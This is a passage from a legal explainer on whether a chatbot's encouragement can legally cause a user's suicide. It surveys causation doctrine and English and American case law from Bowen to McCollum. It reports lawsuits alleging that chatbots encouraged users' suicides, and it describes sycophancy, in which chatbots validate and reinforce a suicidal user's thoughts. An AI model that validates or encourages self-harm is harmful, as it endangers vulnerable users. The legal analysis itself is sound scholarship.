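# When a Chatbot's Encouragement Legally Causes a User's Suicide or Self-Harm

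## What the law must find before words count as a cause of suicide

Since 2024, families in the United States have sued the companies behind several chatbots, alleging that the chatbots encouraged a relative to die by suicide. These lawsuits raise a difficulty that courts have long faced in cases between people, which is that the person who dies also performs the last act. Even if that person would have lived without another's words, the law may not hold the speaker responsible, because it treats the final decision as the dead person's own. In legal terms, the words are then a factual cause of the death but not a legal cause.

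### Factual cause and legal cause

Courts usually decide whether a defendant's conduct was a factual cause of harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without that conduct. Suppose a garage fits a car's brakes badly and the car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. With sound brakes the driver would have stopped, so the garage's work is a factual cause of the injury. The test gives the wrong answer when either of two causes would have been enough alone (the textbook example is two separately lit fires that merge and burn down a house). Partly for that reason, some American courts ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm.

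Conduct can be a factual cause of a suicide without being the only cause or the largest. An illness, a bereavement and a cruel message may each be a factual cause of the same death. Proof is still difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular set of messages. A court has to infer this from what the person wrote, did and told others.

The chain of factual causes also goes back indefinitely. If a bus leaves ten minutes late and a tree falls on it, the late start is a factual cause of the passengers' injuries, because a punctual bus would already have passed the tree. No court would make the bus company pay on that ground alone, because leaving late does not make trees more likely to fall. A legal cause, which American lawyers usually call a proximate cause, is a factual cause close enough to the harm for the law to assign responsibility.

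In civil cases, the main tool for drawing that line is foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected this kind of harm. Foreseeability also helps decide an earlier question, whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. This is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone or, in a few special cases, to protect them. In English and American law, a passer-by who watches a stranger drown has normally broken no duty, but a lifeguard on shift has.

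### When a new act breaks the chain

Conduct that contributes to a harm may not count as its legal cause if somebody else acts in between. If a builder leaves a trench unfenced and a pedestrian stumbles into it in the dark, the builder's carelessness is a legal cause of the injury. But if a man pushes his enemy into the same trench, most courts would blame the man alone. His push is a *novus actus interveniens* (Latin for "new intervening act"), which breaks the chain of causation. The term in American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is "superseding cause".

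The rule does not apply where the defendant had a duty to guard against the very thing that happened. A decorator who goes out and leaves a client's front door unlocked may have to pay for what a thief takes, even though the thief acted deliberately, because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

The injured person's own act can also break the chain of causation, and this is how the doctrine usually applies to suicide. Much then depends on whether the act was voluntary, a word with a narrower meaning in law than in conversation. The act must be free, deliberate and informed. For example, a person who orders spirits and drinks them acts voluntarily, but a person who drinks juice without knowing that a companion has laced it with spirits does not.

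The leading authority in English criminal law is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, a 2007 decision of the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. A man had supplied a drug to an adult who took it and died. Asked when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the user takes the drug freely, the Lords answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." The Court of Appeal set out the reasoning in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026). The criminal law assumes free will, so a person who persuades another to act does not, in general, cause the act. The Lords adopted a comparison by the legal scholar Glanville Williams, that urging may make an act very much more likely but does not cause it in the way a stove causes a kettle to boil. They listed exceptions for the young, people not fully responsible for their actions, the vulnerable, and cases of duress, necessity, deception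 and mistake. Nearly every attempt to treat encouragement as the cause of a suicide must rely on one of those exceptions or find another way to avoid the rule.

The issue in *Field* was which deceptions make a person's decision uninformed. Benjamin Field had deceived Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher of 69, into believing that they were in a loving relationship, and Farquhar drank whisky that Field had given him without knowing that Field wanted him to die. A jury convicted Field of murder in 2019. The Court of Appeal upheld the verdict in 2021, comparing Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters deep water because a friend has falsely promised to help. In April 2026 a different panel of the court rejected the comparison and quashed the conviction, because the swimmer relies on the promise in deciding to swim, whereas there was no evidence that Farquhar, who often drank whisky, thought himself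 in danger or counted on Field to rescue him. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed in a ruling reported in December 2026. According to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*, a decision to drink does not become uninformed merely because the supplier secretly intends it to be fatal. The deception must therefore bear on the decision itself.

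American law has no single counterpart to *Kennedy*. *The Puzzle of Inciting Suicide* (Binder and Chiesa, 2018) describes two competing conceptions of causation in American law, which it calls utilitarian and libertarian. Under the utilitarian conception, people are responsible for every probable result that would not have happened without their conduct, so encouraging a suicide can count as causing the death. Under the libertarian conception, people are responsible only for their own voluntary acts, and another person's independent choice takes over responsibility for what follows, so encouragement generally doesn't count as a cause. American courts draw on the utilitarian conception when they apply foreseeability tests and on the libertarian one when they treat suicide as a superseding cause, and they sometimes use both in the same judgment.

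### Three legal routes

Proof of causation matters more for some kinds of liability than for others. Prosecutors can charge homicide or an encouragement offence, which is a separate crime of encouraging or assisting suicide or self-harm. Families can bring a civil claim for damages, usually alleging that the defendant was negligent or sold a defective product.

| | Homicide | Encouragement offence | Civil claim |
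|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | Normally the state | Normally the state | The dead person's family or estate, or a user who survived |
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not |
| Mental state | Murder: usually intention to kill or cause serious injury. Involuntary manslaughter: recklessness, gross negligence or an unlawful act | Usually intention to encourage or assist | Negligence: none beyond a failure to take reasonable care. Defective product: often none |
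| Does it require causation? | Yes, factual and legal | Often not | Yes, factual and legal |

Homicide law used to require a blow, Binder and Chiesa explain, but the only conduct the prosecution must prove today is conduct that caused the death, so the definition does not exclude words. The realistic charge is usually involuntary manslaughter, an unintended killing by reckless, grossly negligent or unlawful conduct. A Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of this crime in 2017 for urging her boyfriend to kill himself, though such convictions are rare.

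Someone who urges another person to commit a crime is ordinarily guilty as an accomplice. When suicide stopped being a crime, people who encouraged it could no longer be accomplices, so the law needed a separate offence to punish them. In England and Wales, section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961 makes encouraging or assisting suicide an offence. The prosecution must prove an act capable of encouraging or assisting suicide and an intention to encourage or assist it. It need not prove that anyone died or attempted suicide, or that the defendant knew the person encouraged. The Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), must consent to any charge, and the maximum sentence is 14 years, according to the CPS's policy for such cases, *Suicide* (2010). The Online Safety Act 2023 added a parallel offence for serious self-harm.

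Most American states also make assisting suicide a crime. Binder and Chiesa found that only a few of these statutes cover encouragement alone, and that courts applying those few have often still required some tangible help. Binder and Chiesa see this lesser offence as a compromise between treating suicide as a harm to prevent and treating it as a choice to respect.

A civil claim requires less certainty than a criminal case and no guilty mind, but the family must still prove causation. In negligence, they must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused the death. In some American states, the family can prove the carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a safety statute meant to prevent this kind of harm. This is called negligence per se, and it does not remove the need to prove causation. A product claim focuses on the product rather than the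 maker's behaviour. The family may allege a design defect, meaning a design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous, or a failure to warn. For example, a ladder whose rungs give way under an ordinary adult has a design defect even if the manufacturer was careful, but an injured buyer must also show that the rungs caused the fall.

### How a chatbot produces a reply, and why that strains the scheme

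All of these rules developed for a human speaker who chose the words. A chatbot's replies come from a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that the model builds a reply piece by piece, predicting what should come next from the user's message and the words already produced. It seldom copies a passage from its training text, and it can generate a harmful reply that resembles no single document it learned from. Word selection is also partly random, so the same message can produce different replies.

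The developer (the company that trains the model and offers the service) shapes the chatbot's replies at several points. After the first round of training, people or other models rate sample replies, and further training shifts the model toward the kind that scored well. A system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see, precedes each conversation and may give the chatbot a role, a tone or rules about dangerous subjects. If the service has a memory feature, it adds details from earlier sessions, so a remark from last month can affect tonight's answer. Safety filters, usually separate programs, check messages or draft replies and may block a reply or display a crisis line's number.

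A chatbot can send a user a sentence that nobody at the company wrote, read or expected, which is a problem for any crime that requires a mental state. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, considers this problem in its 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*. In one of the paper's scenarios, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, a company uses an autonomous system to write to investors. If no employee checked the messages, no employee knew that they were false. The PPC Land article also notes a possible causation defence, in which a company argues that an output it did not predict was an intervening cause.

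The chatbot cannot be held liable in the company's place because it has no legal personality, so it cannot be a defendant, own money or serve a sentence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. Its draft statement on AI starts from this point and concludes that responsibility must rest with people and companies under existing negligence law, as Bird & Bird's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement* reports. The Law Commission was less sure that existing law would always make someone liable. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes its warning about "liability gaps", in which no person or company is responsible for what an AI system does.

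Chatbots often agree with and validate what a user says, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. One likely reason is that people give agreeable replies good ratings. A human who encourages a suicide usually has a motive that a jury can examine, such as malice or money, but a sycophantic reply may reinforce a suicidal thought with no intention behind it. Sycophancy also complicates factual cause, because the thought came from the user and a court must ask how much the chatbot's agreement added.

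The user may be a child or a severely ill adult, and *Kennedy* excepts such people from its assumption of free and informed choice. A developer will seldom know a user as a spouse or doctor would, but it may hold a written record of everything the user typed, which bears on what the developer could have foreseen.

### The periods of the law

The relevant law developed over overlapping periods. Between 1816 and 2007, courts and legislatures came to treat suicide as the dead person's own act, and from about 1960 civil courts worked out when someone else could still be liable for it. Cases from 2005 to 2025 about strangers who urged suicide over the internet raised conflicts between encouragement offences and free speech. The Carter prosecution, over a death in 2014, ended in 2020 when the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Since 2006, prosecutors have also tried to hold abusive partners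 responsible for suicides. The chatbot lawsuits concern events from 2023 onwards, and a second wave began in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged their son's suicide. Research on how chatbots answer at-risk users, meaning those whose messages show suicidal thoughts, plans or self-harm, has accumulated over the same years, and statutes specific to chatbot developers date from 2025 and 2026.

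## How suicide came to be treated as the dead person's own act, 1816–2007

Until 1961, English law treated suicide as a kind of murder, the murder of oneself. The American colonies inherited this view. Under it, anyone who encouraged a suicide had taken part in a murder, so courts did not need to ask whether one person can cause another's free choice. That question became important only as suicide ceased to be a crime.

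### The adviser as murderer

In September 1815 a Massachusetts court sentenced Jonathan Jewett to death for killing his father. George Bowen, in the next cell, could talk to him freely. According to the evidence summarised in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Bowen*, Bowen repeatedly urged Jewett to kill himself and so disappoint the sheriff and the crowd expected at the execution. Jewett died by suicide the night before he was due to be executed. The state tried Bowen for murder in September 1816.

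The charge rested on English common law, the judge-made rules that Massachusetts had adopted. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court later set out those rules in *Commonwealth v. Mink* (1877). Under them, a person who died by suicide was a felon, whose goods went to the Crown and whose body was buried in the highway. (Massachusetts did not take the property, but a 1660 statute required burial by the road under a cartload of stones.) Anyone who persuaded another person to die by suicide was guilty of murder if present at the death, and was an accessory if absent. In practice accessories went free, because a court could not try an accessory before convicting the principal, who was dead.

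Chief Justice Isaac Parker told Bowen's jury to decide whether the advice had procured Jewett's death, and his instruction, printed in *Com'th v. Bowen*, made this fairly easy to prove. The prosecution did not have to show that Jewett would have lived if Bowen had kept quiet. The jurors were to presume that advice had its intended effect unless there was evidence to the contrary, such as Jewett having scoffed at it. Even if Jewett had strong motives of his own, "one word of additional advice might have turned the scale". It made no difference that he had only hours to live. But if Jewett had decided to kill himself before he ever spoke to Bowen and took the conversation for idle talk, the verdict should reflect that.

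The jury found Bowen not guilty. In a history of the case, the archivist McCarthy (2021) attributes the acquittal to doubt about whether the advice contributed at all to the death. The original law report, which Binder and Chiesa quote, gives this only as the probable reason.

Parker could relax the test of factual cause because the indictment treated Bowen as a participant in Jewett's crime, and an accomplice can be guilty even if his help made no difference to the outcome. The prosecution probably lost on factual cause anyway. A note printed with Parker's instruction reports only two authorities supporting it, a passage in a seventeenth-century volume of reports and a sentence in Blackstone's *Commentaries*. Later Massachusetts judges still accepted the instruction as good law, and the judge who convicted Michelle Carter in 2017 mentioned the case when he announced his verdict.

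### What decriminalisation changed

In *Sanders v. State* (1908), a Texas court heard the case of a man who had supplied poison to a woman who took it. Suicide was not a crime in Texas, so she had committed no offence to which he could be an accomplice. The court also dismissed the murder charge, because she had taken the poison voluntarily, knowing what it might do.

Other courts rejected this view. In *Blackburn v. State* (1872), the Ohio court held that the dead person's willingness was immaterial, because the law protects even the lives of those who no longer want to live. In *State v. Jones* (1910), the South Carolina court approved an instruction that compared the inciter of a suicide with someone who hires a killer. On that comparison, the victim's free choice doesn't excuse the inciter, just as the killer's doesn't excuse the employer. The usual answer is that the employer is guilty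 as a party to the killer's crime, and there is no such crime when the victim acts alone and suicide is lawful.

Legislatures filled the gap with a separate offence. In England, section 1 of the Suicide Act 1961 abolished the crime of suicide, and section 2 made it an offence to aid, abet, counsel or procure another person's suicide. Parliament took those four verbs from the law of accomplices, so the Act kept accomplices liable even though suicide itself was no longer a crime. Parliament has since reworded the offence.

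The American equivalent is section 210.5 of the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed in 1962. The section has two parts:

- Causing a suicide is criminal homicide only if the defendant does so purposely and by force, duress or deception.
- Purposely aiding or soliciting a suicide is a separate offence. It is a serious felony if the conduct causes a suicide or an attempt, and a misdemeanour if it does not.

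In Binder and Chiesa's example of the first kind of case, someone threatens to kill a child unless the child's parent commits suicide, and the parent does so. If nobody threatens or deceives the person who dies, the encourager can be guilty only of the second offence.

Without the restriction in Section 210.5, a person who successfully encouraged a suicide would be guilty of murder under the Code's general rule on causation. Under that rule, a defendant causes any result that he intended and that would not have happened without his conduct, even if another person's decision came in between. Not every state that adopted the general rule also adopted the restriction. Pennsylvania requires force, duress or deception, while Hawaii treats intentionally causing a suicide as manslaughter and does not list the means.

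If suicide is lawful, it is not obvious why helping with it should be a crime. One explanation is that helpers may have selfish motives, such as an inheritance, and that people considering suicide are easy to manipulate. The Code's drafters argued instead that being willing to take part in ending someone's life threatens the sanctity of life, even when that person consents or asks for help. The fear of manipulation fits the homicide rule, but the drafters' reason is a better fit for the second offence, which does not require the prosecution to prove manipulation.

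### The voluntary-act principle

*Causation in the Law* (1959), by the Oxford legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, is the fullest defence of the idea that a free choice breaks the chain of causation. They held that a later act relieves the first person of responsibility if it is free, deliberate and informed. In one of their examples, a man drops a lit cigarette in some bracken. The flames are dying when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. In their view, the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker did not, even though there would have been no flames without the cigarette. If a breeze had revived the flames instead, the smoker would have caused the fire.

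Their first reason for separating the stranger from the breeze was that people ordinarily explain events this way. An investigator will trace a fire back past the wind and the dry bracken but stop at a deliberate act. They later added a moral reason, which was that people's sense of themselves as separate persons depends on treating their actions as their own.

Glanville Williams, whose comparison with a boiling kettle the House of Lords adopted in *Kennedy*, argued that urging someone to commit a crime does not count as causing it. If it did, the person who urged the crime would be a principal, and the law would never have needed the category of accomplice. Binder and Chiesa also cite a practical argument from the nineteenth-century writer Francis Wharton, who feared that without such a limit on causation, litigants would sue the richest person near an injury.

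The opposing view goes back to John Stuart Mill, who regarded the cause of an event as all the conditions without which it would not have happened. That view gives no reason to single out the last human decision, and later writers in the same tradition added that decisions are often as predictable as the weather. This is a serious objection to the claim that choices have no causes, but a court can accept it and still apply the voluntary-act principle. The court may find that a persuader influenced a decision and still hold, as a matter of responsibility, that the decision belonged to the person who made it.

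The exceptions cover acts that are not free, informed or deliberate. A coerced act is not free, and an act based on deception is not informed. A young child or a person with a severe mental disorder may be unable to act freely or to deliberate. These exceptions are much older than Hart and Honoré's book. The seventeenth-century passage that the prosecutor relied on in *Bowen* included a man who gives a messenger poison as medicine for someone else, and another who gives a "madman" a sword and tells him whom to kill. In both cases the man who gave the instruction was the murderer, because the messenger or madman was only his instrument.

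### Stephenson: destroying the victim's freedom

*Stephenson v. State* shows how one of these exceptions can make a defendant guilty of murder even when the victim's own act contributed to her death. In March 1925 David Stephenson, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Indiana, forced Madge Oberholtzer onto an overnight train and violently assaulted her. The next day, while still under the control of his men, she obtained poison and swallowed it. According to the indictment, Stephenson and his associates refused her requests for a doctor and held her for another day. She died in April. A jury convicted Stephenson of second-degree murder and sentenced him to life in prison.

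In *Stephenson v. State* (1932), the Supreme Court of Indiana upheld D. C. Stephenson's conviction for the death of a woman he had assaulted, although she took the poison herself. The court held that her act did not break the chain of causation if the natural and probable result of his treatment was to leave her "distracted and mentally irresponsible", which was a question for the jury. It also held that the trial judge was right to refuse a defence request to tell the jury to acquit if she took the poison after the assault had ended, because that instruction ignored what the assault might have done to her mind. Justice Martin, who dissented, accepted the same test. In the extract printed in Famous Trials' *Key Evidence in the 1925 Trial of D. C. Stephenson*, he describes it as common to all the opinions and adds that she must have taken the poison as a result of that mental state.

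The decision is compatible with the voluntary-act principle, since Stephenson had destroyed the freedom that would otherwise have made the suicide his victim's own act. But the court also called the suicide a natural and probable consequence of his threats, a claim Binder and Chiesa find factually implausible. Someone who talks a calm and competent adult into suicide may be guilty of homicide if the death only has to be foreseeable, but not if the defendant must have destroyed the victim's ability to choose.

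### Campbell and Kevorkian: the last act

Michigan once had one of the country's harshest rules on assisting suicide. In *People v. Roberts* (1920), its Supreme Court upheld the first-degree murder conviction of a man who had supplied poison to his terminally ill wife at her request. In *People v. Campbell* (1983), Michigan's intermediate appeal court considered whether that rule still applied. The defendant had given another man a weapon and encouraged him to kill himself, and the man did so. The court quashed the murder charge.

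The court decided the case by defining murder as killing someone, which Campbell had not done. It treated *Roberts* as superseded and found support in other states, most of which punished assisting suicide as a lesser offence and hardly ever as murder. Michigan had no offence of assisting suicide at the time, so Campbell had committed no crime. The judges also doubted that the common law had ever made inciting suicide a crime. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the English authorities that the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had collected a century earlier, but the result did not depend on it.

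Courts elsewhere were moving in the opposite direction. Binder and Chiesa found that between 1979 and 1992, courts in Montana, Iowa, Florida and New York allowed homicide charges against people who had helped with a suicide, each time because the death was foreseeable. In the New York case, *People v. Duffy*, the defendant had given a weapon to a drunk and despondent 17-year-old and goaded him to use it. A court that followed Hart and Honoré might have reached the same result because of the boy's age and condition. In all four cases the defendant had provided the weapon, so none is authority for treating words alone as homicide.

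*People v. Kevorkian* (1994) seems to have halted that movement. In 1991, Jack Kevorkian, a doctor who campaigned for assisted dying, provided two patients who had painful, debilitating conditions with devices for ending their lives. He stayed with them while they used the devices, and prosecutors charged him with murder. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that theory, overruled *Roberts*, and limited murder to defendants who take part in the final act that causes death. It held that a defendant who is merely involved in the events leading up to the death, for instance by providing the means, should be charged with assisting suicide.

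To reach that line, the court used assisted suicide cases to decide what "causing death" meant in the law of murder. It reasoned that legislatures could not have regarded assistance as killing, since they had made it a separate and lesser crime. This argument concerns what legislatures intended and has little bearing on causation in the ordinary sense, because the patients might well have lived longer without the devices. It also applies only where a legislature has created the lesser offence. Massachusetts had not created one, so its prosecutors could charge only homicide when Carter's case arose.

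### Kennedy: a choice with the syringe already prepared

Marco Bosque died in a London hostel in 1996, soon after injecting himself with heroin. He had asked for something to help him sleep, and Simon Kennedy had prepared the dose and handed him the syringe. Nobody suggested that Bosque wanted to die, but *Kennedy* is relevant to suicide because it tested how much a defendant can do before the law stops treating the final act as the victim's own.

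The Court of Appeal had upheld Kennedy's manslaughter conviction. According to LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, it ruled that a jury could convict if Kennedy had handed over the drug "for immediate injection" and the two men were engaged in a single activity of administering it. The House of Lords rejected this in 2007. According to the extracts in *Causing trouble* (2007), a legal commentary, the relevant statute distinguished between administering a drug to someone else and taking it oneself. Bosque knew what he was doing and had a choice, so the act was his. Kennedy could not be an accomplice either, because Bosque had committed no crime by injecting himself.

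The Lords applied the principle so strictly that they overruled an earlier case in which the defendant had held a belt tight around the user's arm during the injection. If physical help of that kind does not make a defendant the cause of a competent adult's act, encouragement alone is even less likely to. American courts have mostly reached the opposite result in drug-death cases. In 1990, for example, a Massachusetts court held that a known addict's use of heroin is a foreseeable result of selling it to him. That ruling is consistent with the principle that a free choice breaks the chain of causation, since an addict's choice may not be free.

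### A harm to prevent and a choice to respect

By 2007 the English criminal rule was clear, but American law was inconsistent. When Binder and Chiesa surveyed it, 38 states used some form of foreseeability to define causation in criminal cases. Suicide is common and often foreseeable, so this definition should have led to many homicide convictions in those states for encouraging or assisting suicide, but there had been very few.

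Part of the explanation is that it is hard to prove encouragement made any difference. The rest, Binder and Chiesa argue, is that the law treats suicide as both a harm and a choice to respect. If it were only a harm, helping would deserve the same punishment as helping with a murder, and if it were only a choice to respect, helping would be no crime. The actual offences fall in between, and Binder and Chiesa interpret them as punishing complicity in an act that is partly justified and partly excused. The justification is that a competent person has chosen the act. The excuse is that threats of punishment cannot deter someone who intends to die, and that the choice may not have been fully free. The helper shares the benefit of the justification, so the sentence is lower than for homicide, but the excuse covers only the suicidal person, so the helper remains liable.

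This theory explains the pattern of American statutes better than the voluntary-act principle alone, which can explain why assisting suicide is not homicide but not why it is a crime. The theory is less useful to a judge in a particular case, because criminal causation is all or nothing. Either the suicide breaks the chain of causation and the defendant is not guilty of homicide, or it does not and he is responsible for the whole death. Civil courts, by contrast, can often divide responsibility between the parties.

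### Is a suicidal crisis ever a free choice?

The voluntary-act principle protects an encourager only if the person who died was acting freely. One answer is that people in a suicidal crisis rarely act freely. Binder and Chiesa cite psychological research showing that misery and the belief that nothing will relieve it can both be symptoms of depression. People also tend to give too much weight to their current feelings and underestimate how well they will adapt after a catastrophe such as a disabling accident. On this evidence, many people who feel certain that their lives cannot improve are mistaken.

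The opposite answer is that illness and distress do not automatically remove a person's capacity to decide. Susan Stefan, a legal scholar and advocate for the rights of people with mental illness whom Binder and Chiesa discuss, defends this position. She argues that emotional pain can be as disabling as physical pain, and she disputes the widely repeated figure that 90 per cent of people who die by suicide have a mental illness. She is concerned that if a diagnosis were enough to make a decision involuntary, it could also justify overriding a patient's decisions about treatment.

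Neither answer holds for everyone. Errors of judgement do not make a choice involuntary, since the law routinely holds people to bad decisions. The evidence about depression is stronger because it bears on whether the choice was informed. A person whose illness makes them believe that no help exists is wrong about the fact that matters most. An acute crisis may also leave someone little chance to deliberate. A court therefore needs evidence of the particular person's state of mind at the time, not just a general view about suicide.

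The cases also leave open whether the defendant must have caused the loss of freedom. In *Stephenson* the attacker had caused his victim's mental state, as the Indiana test required. Duress and deception, two of the exceptions in *Kennedy*, also depend on another person's conduct. But the exception for "the vulnerable" refers only to the condition of the person who acts, not its cause. Nobody in *Kennedy* relied on an exception, so the Lords did not define the term. Someone who encourages a person already in crisis would fall outside the Indiana test but might come within the English exception.

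## When civil courts held others liable for a suicide, 1960–2024

Before 1960, most American civil courts treated suicide as a superseding cause, so a family could recover nothing for a relative's death even if they proved that the defendant had injured him and that he would otherwise have lived. The leading case was *Scheffer v. Washington City Railroad* (1881), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a claim over the suicide of a passenger hurt in a railway accident. In California, whose law governs most of the lawsuits over ChatGPT, no reported decision addressed the question until 1960.

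Courts had by then begun to make an exception for people who were too ill to control their actions. A Massachusetts court allowed such claims in 1903, but only if the person had acted on an "uncontrollable impulse" or in a delirium or frenzy, without consciously willing the act. The California Court of Appeal (1943) was less strict in a pension case about a man who died nine years after his injury. It accepted that someone who behaves rationally most of the time may still act on an insane impulse at the moment of death.

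### Tate v. Canonica

Justin Tate's widow and children alleged that several people had threatened and accused him in front of friends, relatives and business associates to humiliate him, and that he became so disturbed that he killed himself. A trial judge dismissed the case. On appeal, the defendants argued that suicide always breaks the chain of causation, but Justice Duniway disagreed in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). He thought the older decisions rested on an unstated assumption that suicide was a crime, which it had never been in California.

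Duniway regarded "superseding cause" as a misleading name for a policy decision about whether a defendant should pay for a death he had in fact helped to cause. Duniway thought the decision depended largely on the defendant's intent.

A defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress is liable if he did cause it and the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. The family does not have to prove that he wanted the death or could have foreseen it, or that the dead person had lost control. But it must prove that he meant to cause the distress, not just that he acted deliberately and harm followed.

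If the defendant was merely careless, the old rule still applied and the suicide broke the chain of causation, unless the carelessness had caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. Some courts had asked whether the person knew what he was doing. Duniway thought that test was too narrow and asked whether the person could have decided against suicide and held back despite the illness.

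A third group of cases involved a special duty to the person who died. Courts had held hospitals liable for failing to guard patients who were a danger to themselves. Some states also had statutes that made bar owners liable to a customer's family for selling the customer too much alcohol, and several courts applied these statutes to suicides. Courts did not accept the argument that the suicide was voluntary as a defence in either kind of case.

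Duniway left open whether a careless defendant could be liable for a truly voluntary suicide that was reasonably foreseeable. The question matters for anyone who was ill before meeting the defendant and kept some control to the end, because the exception for uncontrollable impulses fits such a person badly. The court in *Tate* also set out these rules without testing them on evidence, and only gave the family a chance to rewrite their complaint.

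### Therapists and other counsellors

The cases about special duties mostly concern a failure to prevent a suicide. By default, nobody has to protect a stranger. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he did. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows a patient is likely to injure an identifiable person must take reasonable care to prevent the injury, including by warning that person.

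*Tarasoff* does not require a therapist to warn anyone about a patient's risk of suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), parents argued that their daughter's psychiatrist should have told them she was suicidal. The California Court of Appeal disagreed, saying that *Tarasoff* had allowed therapists to break a confidence only to prevent danger to others and that a wider duty might deter people from seeking treatment. The court added that a psychiatrist who treats a suicidal patient carelessly may still be liable for malpractice, but it dismissed the parents' claim because they had sued too late.

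The state's Supreme Court then had to decide whether counselors who are not therapists owe any similar duty. Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of a large Protestant church near Los Angeles, died by suicide in 1979, three weeks after an earlier attempt. While recovering in hospital, he had told two pastors he was sorry he had survived, and they did not pass this on. His parents sued the church and four pastors for failing to refer him to a psychiatrist.

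In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), Chief Justice Lucas held that the pastors had no duty to prevent Nally's suicide. California courts had imposed that duty only on hospitals and psychiatrists caring for a patient, and the pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings. Knowing that someone may be suicidal does not by itself create a duty. Lucas also feared that liability would discourage voluntary and unpaid help, and he thought it impractical, and perhaps unconstitutional, for courts to set standards for religious advice.

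He called the causal connection "tenuous at best". Another referral would probably have changed little, because five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally after his first attempt, many of them at the pastors' urging, and his parents had refused to have him admitted to a psychiatric hospital.

All seven judges agreed that the claim failed, but the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Reject 'Clergy Malpractice' Claim in Suicide* reports that they split five to two on whether the pastors had a duty. Justice Kaufman, who thought they did, relied on evidence that the church had advertised its competence. A guide by one of the pastors listed deep depression and suicide among the problems that its counsellors could treat. Kaufman would have required counsellors who invite such trust to recognise their limits and advise a suicidal person to see a doctor, which he thought these pastors had done.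 The majority's position was closer to his than the vote suggests, because a footnote left room for liability where counsellors who are not therapists "hold themselves out as professionals".

*Nally* is weaker authority on active encouragement, because the court found no evidence of any. The parents alleged that the pastors' teaching had made suicide seem acceptable, but the trial judge excluded their main exhibit, a recording of a class that one pastor gave about 18 months after the death. The judge did so partly because nothing showed that the pastor had said the same to Nally in private. In a chatbot case, there is usually a record of the conversation itself.

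### McCollum v. CBS: a recording and its listener

John McCollum, a 19-year-old with emotional problems and a history of alcohol abuse, died by suicide in October 1984 while listening to records by the rock singer Ozzy Osbourne that he had played repeatedly that evening. His parents sued Osbourne and his record company, CBS, alleging that the song "Suicide Solution" presented suicide as the only way out and contained half-hidden lyrics urging the listener to act. They also alleged that Osbourne cultivated troubled young fans and addressed them as "you", which could make listeners feel he was speaking to them personally.

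A trial judge dismissed the claim in *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* before hearing evidence, and Justice Croskey (1988) upheld the dismissal. The First Amendment's protection of speech barred the claim unless the music was intended to bring about an imminent suicide and was likely to do so. Croskey found neither intent nor likelihood, because no lyric ordered anyone to do anything at a particular time and, in his view, no reasonable person takes a song as a literal command.

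Croskey held that the claim would have failed even without the First Amendment. He required a very high degree of foreseeability to recognise a duty of care, because liability would burden artistic expression. The parents relied on *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers chasing the disc jockey killed another driver by forcing his car off the road, and the California Supreme Court held the station liable. Croskey distinguished that case because the station had urged its listeners on during a live broadcast, whereas Osbourne had made his recordings years earlier, with no "real time" urging and "no dynamic interaction" with particular listeners.

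The claim that Osbourne intentionally caused the death also failed. Following *Tate*, Croskey required an intent to injure, and the parents could allege only that the defendants released the music knowing that some fragile people would hear it.

Some of these reasons apply only because a record cannot reply. Osbourne could not know that McCollum was listening or that he was ill, and the record was the same for every listener. If the record had responded to what McCollum said, his words might have made the danger foreseeable, and the years between the performance and his death would have mattered much less. The comparison with *Weirum* would also be closer, though not exact, because the station's staff in *Weirum* chose what to broadcast.

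The reasoning about intent applies whether or not a product can reply to the customer, because a company does not intend to hurt its customers just because it knows some of them are fragile. Croskey's concern for artists would also apply to interactive fiction. His point about literal commands depends on the kind of speech involved, so it would protect an obviously fictional story better than a reply that reads as personal advice.

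Other courts have treated speech addressed to the public the same way. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, lists *McCollum* alongside rulings that protected two television programmes and a magazine after children hurt or killed themselves copying what they had seen or read. In 1992 the US Supreme Court let stand two more decisions in Osbourne's favour over the deaths of teenagers in Georgia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992).

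### Reeves and Corr in England

English civil courts have been more willing to hold others liable for a suicide, even though the person who died took the final act. Martin Lynch, aged 29, died by suicide in a London police cell in 1990. The police knew he was a suicide risk, but the doctor they had called thought he was quite sane, according to *Suicide in Custody* (2001), a note on the case. On that evidence he had not acted on an uncontrollable impulse, so the claim had to rest on the police's duty to protect him.

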